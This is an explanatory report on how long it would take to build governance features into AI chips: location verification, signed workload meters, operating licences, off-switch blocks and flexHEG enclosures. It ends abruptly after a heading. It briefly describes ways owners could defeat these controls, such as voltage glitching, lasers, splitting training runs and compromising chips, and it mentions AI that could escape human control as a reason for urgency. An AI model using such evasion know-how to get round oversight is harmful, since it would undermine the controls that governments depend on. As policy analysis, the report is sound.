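# Lead times for building governance features into the world's AI chips

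## What governance features on AI chips are, and the steps before they cover the installed base

A governance feature on an AI chip is a function in the chip, or in hardware attached to it, that lets an outsider verify or limit how or where someone uses the chip. One feature might show an export-control officer that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia is still there. Another might stop a chip from working once its licence runs out. Researchers also call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms or on-chip governance mechanisms. Governments could use them now to enforce export controls, and perhaps later to check that the parties to a treaty on AI are complying. Getting a feature into most of the world's AI chips takes research, legislation, engineering and factory time, and then years for new chips to make up most of those in use.

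### AI chips and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the arithmetic behind modern AI, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, in thousands of parallel streams. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games. A developer of a leading model connects a great many of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The report grew out of a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers.

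Very few companies can make such chips. NVIDIA designs most of them but has no factory of its own, and like most of its rivals it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch firm that is the only seller of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, which keeps newcomers out. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

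Hardware is attractive to regulators because chips are physical objects made in a few factories, while data and algorithms are easily copied across borders. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a small number of allied countries could therefore get a feature into every cutting-edge AI chip. That advantage may shrink as more companies design their own chips, because someone has to build the feature into each design. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have chip projects.

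### Four kinds of feature

**Location verification** usually relies on timing. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number that only this chip holds, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip over fibre, for example, means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found this "ping-based" method, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most feasible approach. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K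 GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and the method doesn't identify who is renting the chip remotely.

**Verified workload reports** are counts of a chip's activity, for instance in clock cycles, that the chip itself records and signs. A regulator can use them to check a developer's statement about the size of a training run without seeing the model or the data. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and signed counts would have let officials verify those reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use that engineers could adapt. It also cites a rating of "low technological readiness" for on-chip mechanisms,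 because functional prototypes do not exist. Even with perfect counters, a developer could split a large run among several data centres or cloud providers and report only some of the pieces.

**Operating licences** let a chip run only while it holds a valid digital permit for a set amount of computation. A meter tracks use, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until its owner obtains a new licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe three safeguards this needs: the chip checks the issuer's signature to rule out forgeries, each licence names a single chip so that it cannot be copied to others, and each carries a serial number that must be higher than the last so that it cannot be used twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock certain functions in its chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes operating licences as a pause button, because a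 body that controlled renewals could halt large training runs on chips already in use.

**Limits on how chips connect** apply to clusters of chips. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at very high speed, so a chip that can do this with only a few others is unsuited to that training but still useful for smaller jobs. In one design, the manufacturer fixes a set of chips in a pod, with fast links inside it and slow links out of it. In another, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and limits how many it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower that limit. Both designs become less effective as developers get better at training over slow connections. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an attacker might need to compromise only a small number of chips, which could then pass data between clusters that look separate.

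### Firmware, root of trust and remote attestation

All of these features run on hardware on the premises of the party being inspected. Whether the hardware's reports can be trusted depends on security technology that ordinary devices already use, though the existing versions may not be strong enough.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A manufacturer can update it after sale but cannot change the circuits, so firmware is the quickest way to add a feature. It is also an obvious target for tampering, because an owner who could load altered firmware could make a meter show any number.

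A root of trust defends against that. It is a small part of the chip, fixed at manufacture, that holds secret keys and on which the rest of the chip's security depends. When the chip starts, the root of trust checks whether the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and can block firmware that doesn't. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that Apple's iPhones use secure hardware in a similar way to keep out unauthorised applications.

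Remote attestation lets someone far away see the result of such a check. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, is a working example, and NVIDIA has described the steps. A program on the customer's server requests measurements of the GPU's current state. The GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA's root of trust. A remote NVIDIA service compares the signed measurements with reference values that NVIDIA created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

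Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not attest it. According to Tom's Hardware, a company representative explained that Blackwell chips have more advanced verification logic than their predecessors. So a feature that customers install as software can still depend on circuits that older chips lack.

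Commercial security features mostly protect a chip's owner from outsiders. A governance feature has to withstand the owner, who has physical access to the chip and as much time as they like to attack it. A tamper-evident chip leaves signs of interference that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, but it does not prevent the interference. A tamper-proof chip withstands any relevant attacker, including a state. CNAS proposes starting with tamper-evidence, which may be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time, and working towards tamper-proofing in later generations. It is unclear how long tamper-proofing will take. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware security challenges as "severe, unsolved".

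### From an idea to the installed base

A hypothetical governance feature is a sealed meter that counts the operations a chip performs and sends a regulator a signed total every month. Six steps would each add delay before most AI compute had a working meter: research, a legal requirement, chip design, manufacture, replacement of older chips, and activation.

Research comes first because nobody yet knows how to build a meter that a determined owner cannot reset. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the work on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling, which makes it hard to seal in a box. Legislators cannot write a precise requirement until engineers have a design that works. Before then, they could require "a meter" without specifying the design, which would encourage chipmakers to install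 the cheapest one, or they could require a particular design, which attackers might break the following year.

Chip designers then wait for the legal requirement. A company could start early, but it would be using engineers' time and silicon area for a meter that the final rule might not accept, while its competitors used theirs to make faster chips.

The next step is chip design, where a short delay can become a long one. Suppose the final rule appears in March, but the company sent its next chip to the factory in February. Changing the silicon after that point, called tape-out, is slow and expensive, so the chip goes on sale without a meter. The meter has to wait for the generation after it, which turns a one-month delay in the rule into a delay of a year or more in the product. Even without such a delay, CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18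 months and four years of effort.

Manufacturing adds more months. The factory builds each chip layer by layer, other plants attach it to its memory, and server makers assemble the chips into racks. If tests at this stage reveal a flaw in the meter's circuits, the designers have to correct it and manufacturing starts over.

The first metered chips then join an installed base of working chips without meters. Turnover is the slow process by which metered chips come to make up a larger share of that base. Every earlier delay makes this step harder, because the industry keeps selling chips without meters while the meter is in development. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about any feature that needs a major redesign, which could take several years to reach production while the pool of ungoverned chips grows. They therefore place a high value on features that engineers can add to existing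 chips. Some versions of location verification may qualify. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a pure-software version as feasible and relatively cheap in the near future, and such a version would need no new silicon.

Activation is an easily overlooked step that requires servers to receive the meters' totals, staff, rules about who may see the data, and legal authority to act on a suspicious reading. Without these, meters could be installed worldwide and go unread. CNAS points out that a government could also choose to delay activation, since having the feature already in the chips would let it respond quickly to a new threat.

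Several of these steps can overlap. A government can fund research while its legislature debates, and an agency can set up its servers while the chips are still being made. The middle steps are harder to overlap, because designers cannot finish a circuit until someone has specified it, and new chips cannot start replacing old ones until the first of them ship.

How early a mandate must come for a government or treaty to rely on the meter in time depends on when one expects dangerous AI. Dangerous AI here means systems that could help someone build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, or that could escape human control. If such systems are two years away and the chain takes six, a mandate for new silicon arrives too late. If they are twenty years away, that could be a reason to begin early, because the chain has ample time to finish. It could also be a reason to hold off, because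 a chain that starts a decade from now would finish in time too, and the chips equipped under today's mandate will be scrap long before anyone needs them.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

Years can pass between when a feature first works in a laboratory and when it covers most AI compute, with the first shipment to customers in between. People who call a feature "available" may mean that it has reached any of these three stages.

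*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the delay-based method of location verification on H100 chips. NVIDIA demonstrated its own location software privately before offering it to customers, according to Wccftech, and announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. About a year later, on 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that the tool covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs and would become a requirement for non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips.

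NVIDIA gave neither a start date for the requirement nor a total for its chips in use, as Voltgrid News observed, so nobody can convert the figure into a share of the world's AI compute. It is about the number of chips in the single training cluster that O'Gara and colleagues use as their example, and far below one smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, of over 450,000 advanced AI chips diverted to China in 2024 and 2025 alone. NVIDIA's count may also include Hopper chips, which the tool monitors without attesting. But a count of chips understates the contribution of new ones, since a Blackwell chip does roughly twice the arithmetic of an H100 or more.

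Some arguments about feasibility may come from mixing up these dates. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The two statements are easier to reconcile if the staff meant that NVIDIA could build the function and the association meant that its members might not be able to apply it reliably to every exported chip by a legal deadline.

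## How long it takes to design a feature into a new chip

NVIDIA's location software runs on chips the company had already designed, but a governance feature that needs new circuits has to be designed into a new chip. The design lead time is the time from a settled specification of the feature to the first sale of chips that include it.

A specification is settled when engineers could start building from it. "The chip must report how much computation it performs" is not a settled specification, because engineers would still need to know which operations to count, how often to sign the total, where the chip keeps its key, and what happens to the count if someone cuts the power. If a law leaves those questions open, the lead time starts only once they are answered.

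### The stages of a chip project

A project begins with the architecture, when designers decide which circuits the chip will contain and how much area and power each one gets. A meter takes up space that they could otherwise use for circuits that make the chip faster.

Next, engineers design the logic, describing the circuits in a programming language made for hardware. Other engineers verify the design by simulating it on huge numbers of test cases and mathematically proving some of its properties. Verification often takes more effort than writing the logic, because engineers can't patch a faulty circuit after sale as they can software.

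Engineers then turn the logic into a layout, a map of where billions of transistors and the wires between them will go. They have to check that every signal arrives on time, and moving one circuit can slow signals elsewhere. When the layout is finished, the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils that print each layer of the chip, so any later change to the silicon needs new masks and usually another factory run.

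The first test chips come back months later. Engineers run them at different temperatures and voltages and usually find faults. Firmware can work around some of these, but others need corrected masks and a new batch of chips. The factory starts producing in volume only after the faults are dealt with.

Chip companies rarely say how long each stage takes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that NVIDIA does not publicise its design timelines, and that some sources give three years from design to rollout for a major change of architecture. The table illustrates how a three-year project might plausibly be split into stages, and is not any company's schedule.

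| Stage | Assumed length | Months since start |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 4 months | 0–4 |
| Logic design and verification | 12 months | 4–16 |
| Layout, ending in tape-out | 5 months | 16–21 |
| Manufacture of the first test chips | 4 months | 21–25 |
| Testing, with one correction and a second factory run | 7 months | 25–32 |
| Volume production, up to the first sales | 4 months | 32–36 |

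On these assumptions tape-out comes 15 months before the first sale.

### Why yearly releases do not mean a one-year wait

NVIDIA releases a new data-centre chip design every one to two years, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an essay that forecasts when governance features might arrive. A new requirement can take longer than that to reach the market because chip projects overlap. For example, a company that spends three years on each chip and launches one every year has three projects running at once, and most of them are too far along to change easily.

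Suppose such a company launches a chip every January, and regulators settle the specification of a meter in January 2027. The chip due in January 2028 went to the factory in October 2026, so it has no meter. Work on the chip due in January 2029 began a year ago, and four months of logic design remain. Its team could reopen the architecture to make room for the meter, but would have to repeat verification and would probably miss the launch date. Work on the chip due in January 2030 is just starting, so its designers can plan for the meter from the first day. The first chips with meters therefore go on sale three years after the specification is settled, after the company has launched two more generations without them.

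The wait also depends on when the specification arrives. If it arrives on the last day of a project's four-month architecture stage, the wait is 32 months. If it arrives a day later, the meter has to wait eight months for the next project to begin, for a total of 44 months. For a company that launches a chip every two years, the worst case is 56 months. More frequent launches shorten the wait for a new project to start, but not the project itself.

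Designers can add a feature late in a chip project by putting it in a separate security processor on the circuit board, beside the main chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this processor can be far slower than the AI chip it monitors, which should make it easier to design. Petrie and Aarne think it is safer to put the feature on the main chip. Signals that never leave the chip are harder for an attacker to alter. The same masks also print the governance circuits and the rest of the chip, so smugglers cannot divert chips before the governance circuits are added.

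A mandate also has to apply to more than one company. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding changes to all leading AI chip designs might take one to four years from when manufacturers actively start work. Each type of chip needs its own preparation, and outsiders need the manufacturer's help because the designs are secret. One company could release its first product with the feature well before the last major designer complies.

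### How long security development takes

The schedule above assumes that engineers know how to build the feature. They often don't know how to build features that must withstand attacks by the chip's owner, and the best-known estimates are mostly about that problem. The CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers calls adequate hardware security the main technical challenge and estimates that development by leading firms would take 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same report for a further four years until deployment is wide enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

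Part of the reason for such a wide range is that the protection needed depends on the attacker. CNAS considers three settings:

- In a **minimally adversarial** setting, the owner will not put much effort into getting round the feature. Firmware that uses the chip's existing security functions may be enough, and *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* thinks this is achievable in months.
- In a **covertly adversarial** setting, the owner will cheat if they expect to get away with it. Tamper-evidence backed by inspections can deter them.
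- In an **openly adversarial** setting, the owner does not mind getting caught. A government that has walked out of a treaty could simply break open its chips. This calls for tamper-proofing, or at least for a chip that destroys its keys or disables itself before the attacker gets in.

The essay says CNAS gave a longer estimate of four to eight years to develop full tamper-proofing. CNAS's own summary gives "up to 4 years" for adequate security and does not divide that range among the three settings. The figures probably describe different levels of security, since the essay says CNAS gave separate times for minimal and ideal solutions. If so, four years could be enough to develop protection that is adequate for some uses, while protection against a determined state would take longer. Anyone who quotes 18 months should therefore say which attacker they mean.

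All these figures count years of work, and the work has barely begun. If leading firms had started when CNAS published its report in January 2024, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. But on-chip meters and off-switches still had no working prototypes in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared. The essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* points out that CNAS seems to assume chip companies will lead the development, but outsiders have done most of the work on tamper protection so far. One such effort, flexHEG, aims to add a secure processor and a sealed enclosure to AI chips. It received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but the essay found no active flexHEG projects when it surveyed the field. The essay subtracts about a year from the CNAS figure for progress since 2024, but describes this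 adjustment as quite uncertain.

The enclosure is a good example of why this work is slow. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as unsolved. Designs for tamper-evident and tamper-responsive hardware exist, but nobody has shown that they can be used with leading AI chips affordably and at scale. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure must let heat out, fit standard server racks, allow for repairs, and not interfere with the fast connections between chips. It must also almost never raise a false alarm, because that could permanently disable a very expensive chip. Engineers can test many of these requirements only by building an enclosure, running it for a while and trying to break it.

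*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to saturate the world's stock. Even five years is less than the shortest total based on CNAS's figures. The gap may come from different assumptions about political will, how much security is enough, or how fast new chips outnumber old ones. Two years seems too short without a crash programme that starts from a nearly finished design.

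Onni Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the paper with Petrie, so their similar upper limits of four years are not independent estimates. The evidence supports a planning range of several years for any feature that needs new, well-protected silicon, but not a precise figure.

### A small circuit with a long lead time

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny "security blocks" through an AI chip, each of which works only while it is authorized. This design is a useful test of the argument, sometimes made, that a governance feature would be quick to add because it would take up so little of the chip.

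Each block enforces its own operating licence. It generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip's owner passes this to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its own circuit. The nonce takes the place of the serial number used in other licensing designs, because an old licence will not match a new nonce. When its allowance runs out, or when the chip has just powered on, the block does not perform a small but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip's results become useless.

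The large number of blocks makes the design secure. An attacker who defeats one block gains almost nothing, and would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

The blocks are small, since the signature check needs only about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Putting 10,000 blocks on an H100 would use 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the chip's 80 billion. Petrie also says that designers routinely build in ready-made circuits from other companies, so adding these blocks would be standard procedure.

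That helps with the logic design, but much of the remaining work depends on where the blocks go. They have to sit on the chip's data paths, and each block slightly delays the signals that pass through it. Petrie suggests placing them where the timing has some slack, but acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the layout. If even one usable path has no block, an owner might rewrite their software to use only that path. So someone has to audit the whole layout, and probably repeat part of the audit after every late change.

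The blocks also need careful verification. A fault in an ordinary circuit might slow a chip down or spoil some results, but a fault in an off-switch could shut down a customer who has done nothing wrong. Petrie thinks the methods companies already use on other circuits can reduce this risk. But Petrie also wants several different kinds of block on each chip, some resistant to quantum computers and some using no cryptography, so that one mathematical breakthrough could not defeat them all. Designers would have to verify each kind separately.

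Petrie would fix the authoriser's public key in the circuit itself, so that nobody could change it after manufacture. The authoriser therefore has to create its keys before tape-out. Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser outside the paper's scope, but if it is to be a treaty body, governments must agree on who holds the keys while the chip is still being designed, more than a year before it goes on sale.

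A chip with off-switches goes through the same factory as any other, and the factory has to print every layer whether the new circuits take up 0.5% of the chip or 50%. Petrie says hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. In an earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie estimated that a firmware-only off-switch would take three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version.

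### Two security features that companies have built

No company has put an off-switch like Petrie's into an AI chip, so the best evidence on lead times comes from commercial security features. One of the closest comparisons is confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, which hides a customer's code and data from whoever runs the machine and lets the customer check remotely that the protection is on. A meter that a regulator could trust would need some of the same capabilities.

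NVIDIA announced the H100 with confidential computing in March 2022 and began selling the chip that autumn, but did not open the feature to general use until April 2024. For about 18 months, customers were buying chips that contained the circuits for the feature, but they could not yet rely on it. Because the hardware was already in place, the delay must have been mostly in the firmware, drivers and testing. A government that counted metered chips from their first sale could think it had a working feature a year or more too early.

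These dates leave out the years of design before the announcement. If NVIDIA took three years to bring the H100 to market, it would have specified the circuits around autumn 2019, and getting from there to general use would have taken roughly four and a half years. Both estimates are inferred from the three-year figure.

Confidential computing also shows that a feature may have to wait for the next generation of chips if the current one lacks a circuit. The H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt the data it exchanges with the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues explain that protecting a job spread over several GPUs would probably need similar hardware on NVLink, the fast connection between them. NVIDIA announced that addition with its next generation, Blackwell, in March 2024, two years after the H100. The missing protection matters a lot for governance because a meter that is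 secure on only one chip at a time would be of little use for a large training run. NVIDIA had paying customers who wanted the NVLink encryption, whereas a governance feature may have none.

In October 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, a shared, open-source design for a root of trust that any company could build into its own data-centre chips. A year later the security firm NCC Group (2023) audited it under a review programme run by the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares hardware designs.

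After NCC Group audited the Caliptra building block in October 2023, chipmakers still had to fit it into their own products. On the illustrative schedule above, a company that added the audited block to a chip just before layout began would have sold its first chip with Caliptra in June 2025 at the earliest, 32 months after the announcement. Most companies would have needed longer, since few have a project at exactly that stage.

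A shared design could still save time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that flexHEG's designers recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan, a similar open design, for their secure processor. They would then start with a root of trust that outsiders had already examined and rival governments could inspect. They would still have to design the circuits that observe the AI chip's work and the enclosure that protects those circuits, which are the parts with the least commercial history.

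### How far AI can shorten the wait

AI could speed up technical development enough to make estimates from 2024 and 2025 too long. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* lists this possibility among the reasons that its own forecast might be wrong. The speedup will vary a lot between stages.

AI should help most before tape-out. Engineers write chip logic as code, so AI systems that can write software, test it and prove things about it can do much of the same work on circuits. Chip designers already use machine learning to help lay out circuits. In the illustrative schedule, the stages before tape-out take 21 months. If AI made all of that work three times as fast, it would take seven months, and the whole project would fall from 36 months to 22. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 15 months.

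Those 15 months are harder to shorten because most of the work is physical. Factory time depends on how many layers a chip has and how quickly the machines can process them. Test engineers need real chips to find out how well a design withstands heat, vibration and wear. AI can help them diagnose faults, and better verification could prevent faults. If better verification avoided a second factory run and saved three months, the 22-month project would take 19.

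Security evaluation also requires testing finished chips, because simulations can help designers prepare for physical attacks but can't establish whether the defences work. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that briefly disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks a signature, so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Other attackers use lasers, or ion beams that can cut and rewire circuits. If evaluators discover a flaw in the silicon, the fix may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

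A treaty would require still more checks, because each side would want to know that the factory had followed the agreed design. Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits to look for changes. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), Ilhan, Withers and colleagues reviewed methods for checking chips from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single one gives enough protection. They propose several layers of checks, carried out by neutral bodies. AI could speed up the analysis of the circuit images, but governments would still have to agree on who takes the samples and whose findings count.

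Attackers can use AI too, so a seal or signature check that looked strong when engineers specified it may be weak by the time the chip goes on sale. A shorter design stage would help, because engineers could finalize the design later and account for newer attacks. Whether governance features arrive sooner also depends on how companies use the time they save. They could add a meter to the next chip, or launch it earlier without one.

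## What can be added to chips already installed

A retrofit adds a governance feature to chips that have already left the factory, through a firmware update or added hardware. This avoids a long wait for engineers to design the feature into a new chip, and another for new chips to replace old ones. But a retrofit can't change the circuits in the old chips, and those chips are already in their owners' buildings.

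### Firmware, replacement parts and enclosures

A firmware update is the fastest way to change the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne explain that the computing, networking and memory components typically have their own firmware, and that engineers could potentially reprogram any of them. Signature checks block altered firmware, and some components also reject versions that are too old, which stops an owner from going back to a version without the feature.

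These checks protect the feature, but they also mean only a manufacturer can issue it. That manufacturer need not be the chip's designer. Several companies make the components around each AI chip, and a regulator could work with one of them instead. Petrie and Aarne give the example of firmware that needs occasional permission from a manufacturer or regulator to keep the chip running. The regulator could renew that permission only after auditors had seen evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. Petrie's estimate of three to six months for a firmware off-switch refers to this kind of feature.

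Firmware gives weaker protection against an owner with physical access, because it relies on whatever security the chip already has. Auditors may also find it hard to confirm what firmware does on a chip whose design is secret.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a second route, which is to replace a server's network card or management controller with a version that also does governance work. The network card carries data between the server and the rest of the cluster, and the management controller is a small processor that manages the server's hardware. They find the network card especially promising because training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, and a governed card could inspect or block that traffic. They also think outside engineers might be able to do this without the chip designer's help. Amazon, a large chip owner, was already developing its own network cards in 2025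 to encrypt all traffic between its servers.

Technicians could also add a device without changing the existing parts. In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 connected GPUs, each tray has eight slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. A device in one of those slots might be able to read the GPU's memory directly, which NVIDIA already allows other companies' hardware to do. However, NVIDIA's confidential computing feature, which protects customers' secrets, currently blocks such access, so NVIDIA might have to modify it before an inspector's device could work alongside it.

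Fitting the parts takes time too. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, and a technician needs two hours to open a server, swap its cards and test it. The 12,500 servers would take 25,000 hours. A crew of 20 technicians, each working 40 hours a week, would need about 31 weeks. That is much shorter than a chip project, and a bigger crew could finish sooner.

Hardware added later is generally easier to detach than circuits inside the chip. The third route, a secure enclosure, addresses this by sealing the chip and the added hardware in one casing. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking what chips have done, provided that nobody could tamper with many of them unnoticed. If a government wants to rely on promises about future use, the enclosure also has to disable the chip when someone breaks in. Because installers would add the enclosure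 after manufacture, the supply chain might need extra checks.

The table compares these routes with new silicon. Except for the figures in years, its entries are rough judgements based largely on the comparison by Petrie and Aarne.

| Route | Time to deploy | Chips within reach | Reliance on the chip designer | Assurance against the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Months, for a simple function | Those with suitable circuits and security | High, unless another component will do | Limited |
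| Added or replaced part | Longer than firmware; no confirmed estimate | Those in servers with a suitable card or slot | Lower | Moderate; depends on how hard the part is to detach |
| Enclosure around chip and part | Unknown, because research is unfinished | Potentially most, with a casing for each type of server | Some, for cooling and layout | Potentially high |
| New circuits in the chip | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | New chips only | Very high | Potentially highest |

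### How flexHEG would work

FlexHEG is short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, offer it as a substitute for an inspector whom rival states would all trust, since no such inspector may exist. It would work as follows:

1. An installer seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a second processor called the guarantee processor. One enclosure can also hold several chips.
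2. All data and instructions going into or out of the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can also read part of the chip's internal state.
3. While the owner runs a job, the guarantee processor records whatever the parties have agreed to check, such as the number of operations.
4. Guarantee processors on different chips exchange signed, encrypted messages and combine their records into one statement about the whole job.
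5. If the parties have also agreed on rules, the guarantee processor can enforce them, for example by refusing to continue a training run that has passed a limit.
6. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign statements. The parties can choose to have it destroy the chip as well.
7. At regular intervals, perhaps every three months, the guarantee processor has to install an update. If it does not, it stops the chip from working.

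The fourth step could let a developer prove compliance without revealing much. Suppose a treaty limits each model to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and a developer trains one on 200,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The total is 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, within the limit. The inspector receives a signed statement that the total was below 10<sup>27</sup> but doesn't learn the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

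The parties also decide who can change the rules. This could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that every party can check it for backdoors. Their design keeps the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

Once flexHEG hardware is in place, regular updates would let governments have a new rule running on every chip about three months after agreeing on it, without waiting for a new generation of chips. A government could therefore start installing the hardware before it knows which rules it will need.

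Petrie and Aarne say that building the guarantee processor into the AI chip or its circuit board would give the best security and access to data but take the longest to deploy. They estimate that changing all leading designs would take one to four years. Based on data from the research group Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for developing leading models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts active work. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, this period would end between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

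Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027 or sooner. Companies were planning enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and AI development after 2030 might still use that hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimated that the integrated version would come too late for much of this construction, which is the main reason they examined retrofits closely. Retrofits might also be the only way to equip chips in countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest generation, or to implement a treaty if governments had not prepared years in advance.

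An estimate of two to four years for retrofitted parts is sometimes credited to Petrie and Aarne, but it should be treated as unconfirmed. When they compare retrofitting with other routes, they say only that it would reduce the time to deployment and the reliance on chip designers. The estimate may come from confusion with their similar ranges for integrated hardware, which are one to four years and 2.7 to 3.9 years.

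There is also little sign that anyone is building the full device. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* found no active flexHEG project, and with 2027 only weeks away, the original goal looks out of reach. Simpler related technology is further along. According to Petrie and Aarne, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing software in April 2025 to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such software runs on the ordinary processors that manage AI chips, so it needs no enclosure, but it relies on those processors' existing security.

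Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They wanted a concerted research effort to begin as soon as possible. The lead time for a retrofitted flexHEG runs from the start of that effort, not from today.

### Location verification, the fastest case

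Location verification needs no enclosure and no new part, only a chip that can sign a message and a server that can time the reply. Because the signal has to go out and back, the speed of light in fibre sets this limit:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore. The server sends a challenge and receives the signed reply six milliseconds later. Over fibre, the chip can therefore be at most 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the regulator assumes the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit rises to 900 kilometres. The regulator can't tell whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur or on nearby Sumatra, but can rule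 out mainland China.

The true distance was half the 600-kilometre limit because cables don't run in straight lines, and routers and the chip take time to respond. Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometres to the limit. To reach the best-case accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres), a regulator would have to account for all but a third of a millisecond of this delay. That requires a server close to the chip and a very steady connection.

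A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean either that the chip is far away or that the network is congested, so the server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which congestion affects least. IAPS finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

The server recognises the chip by its secret key, which is less secure when the owner has physical access to the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their 2026 prototype identified previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy. But they tested it only on a small scale, and a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of GPUs that age and run at different temperatures.

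AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes location verification as needing only a firmware update from NVIDIA. IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a range of ways to check export-control compliance that governments could put in place in about a year.

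### What CSET found

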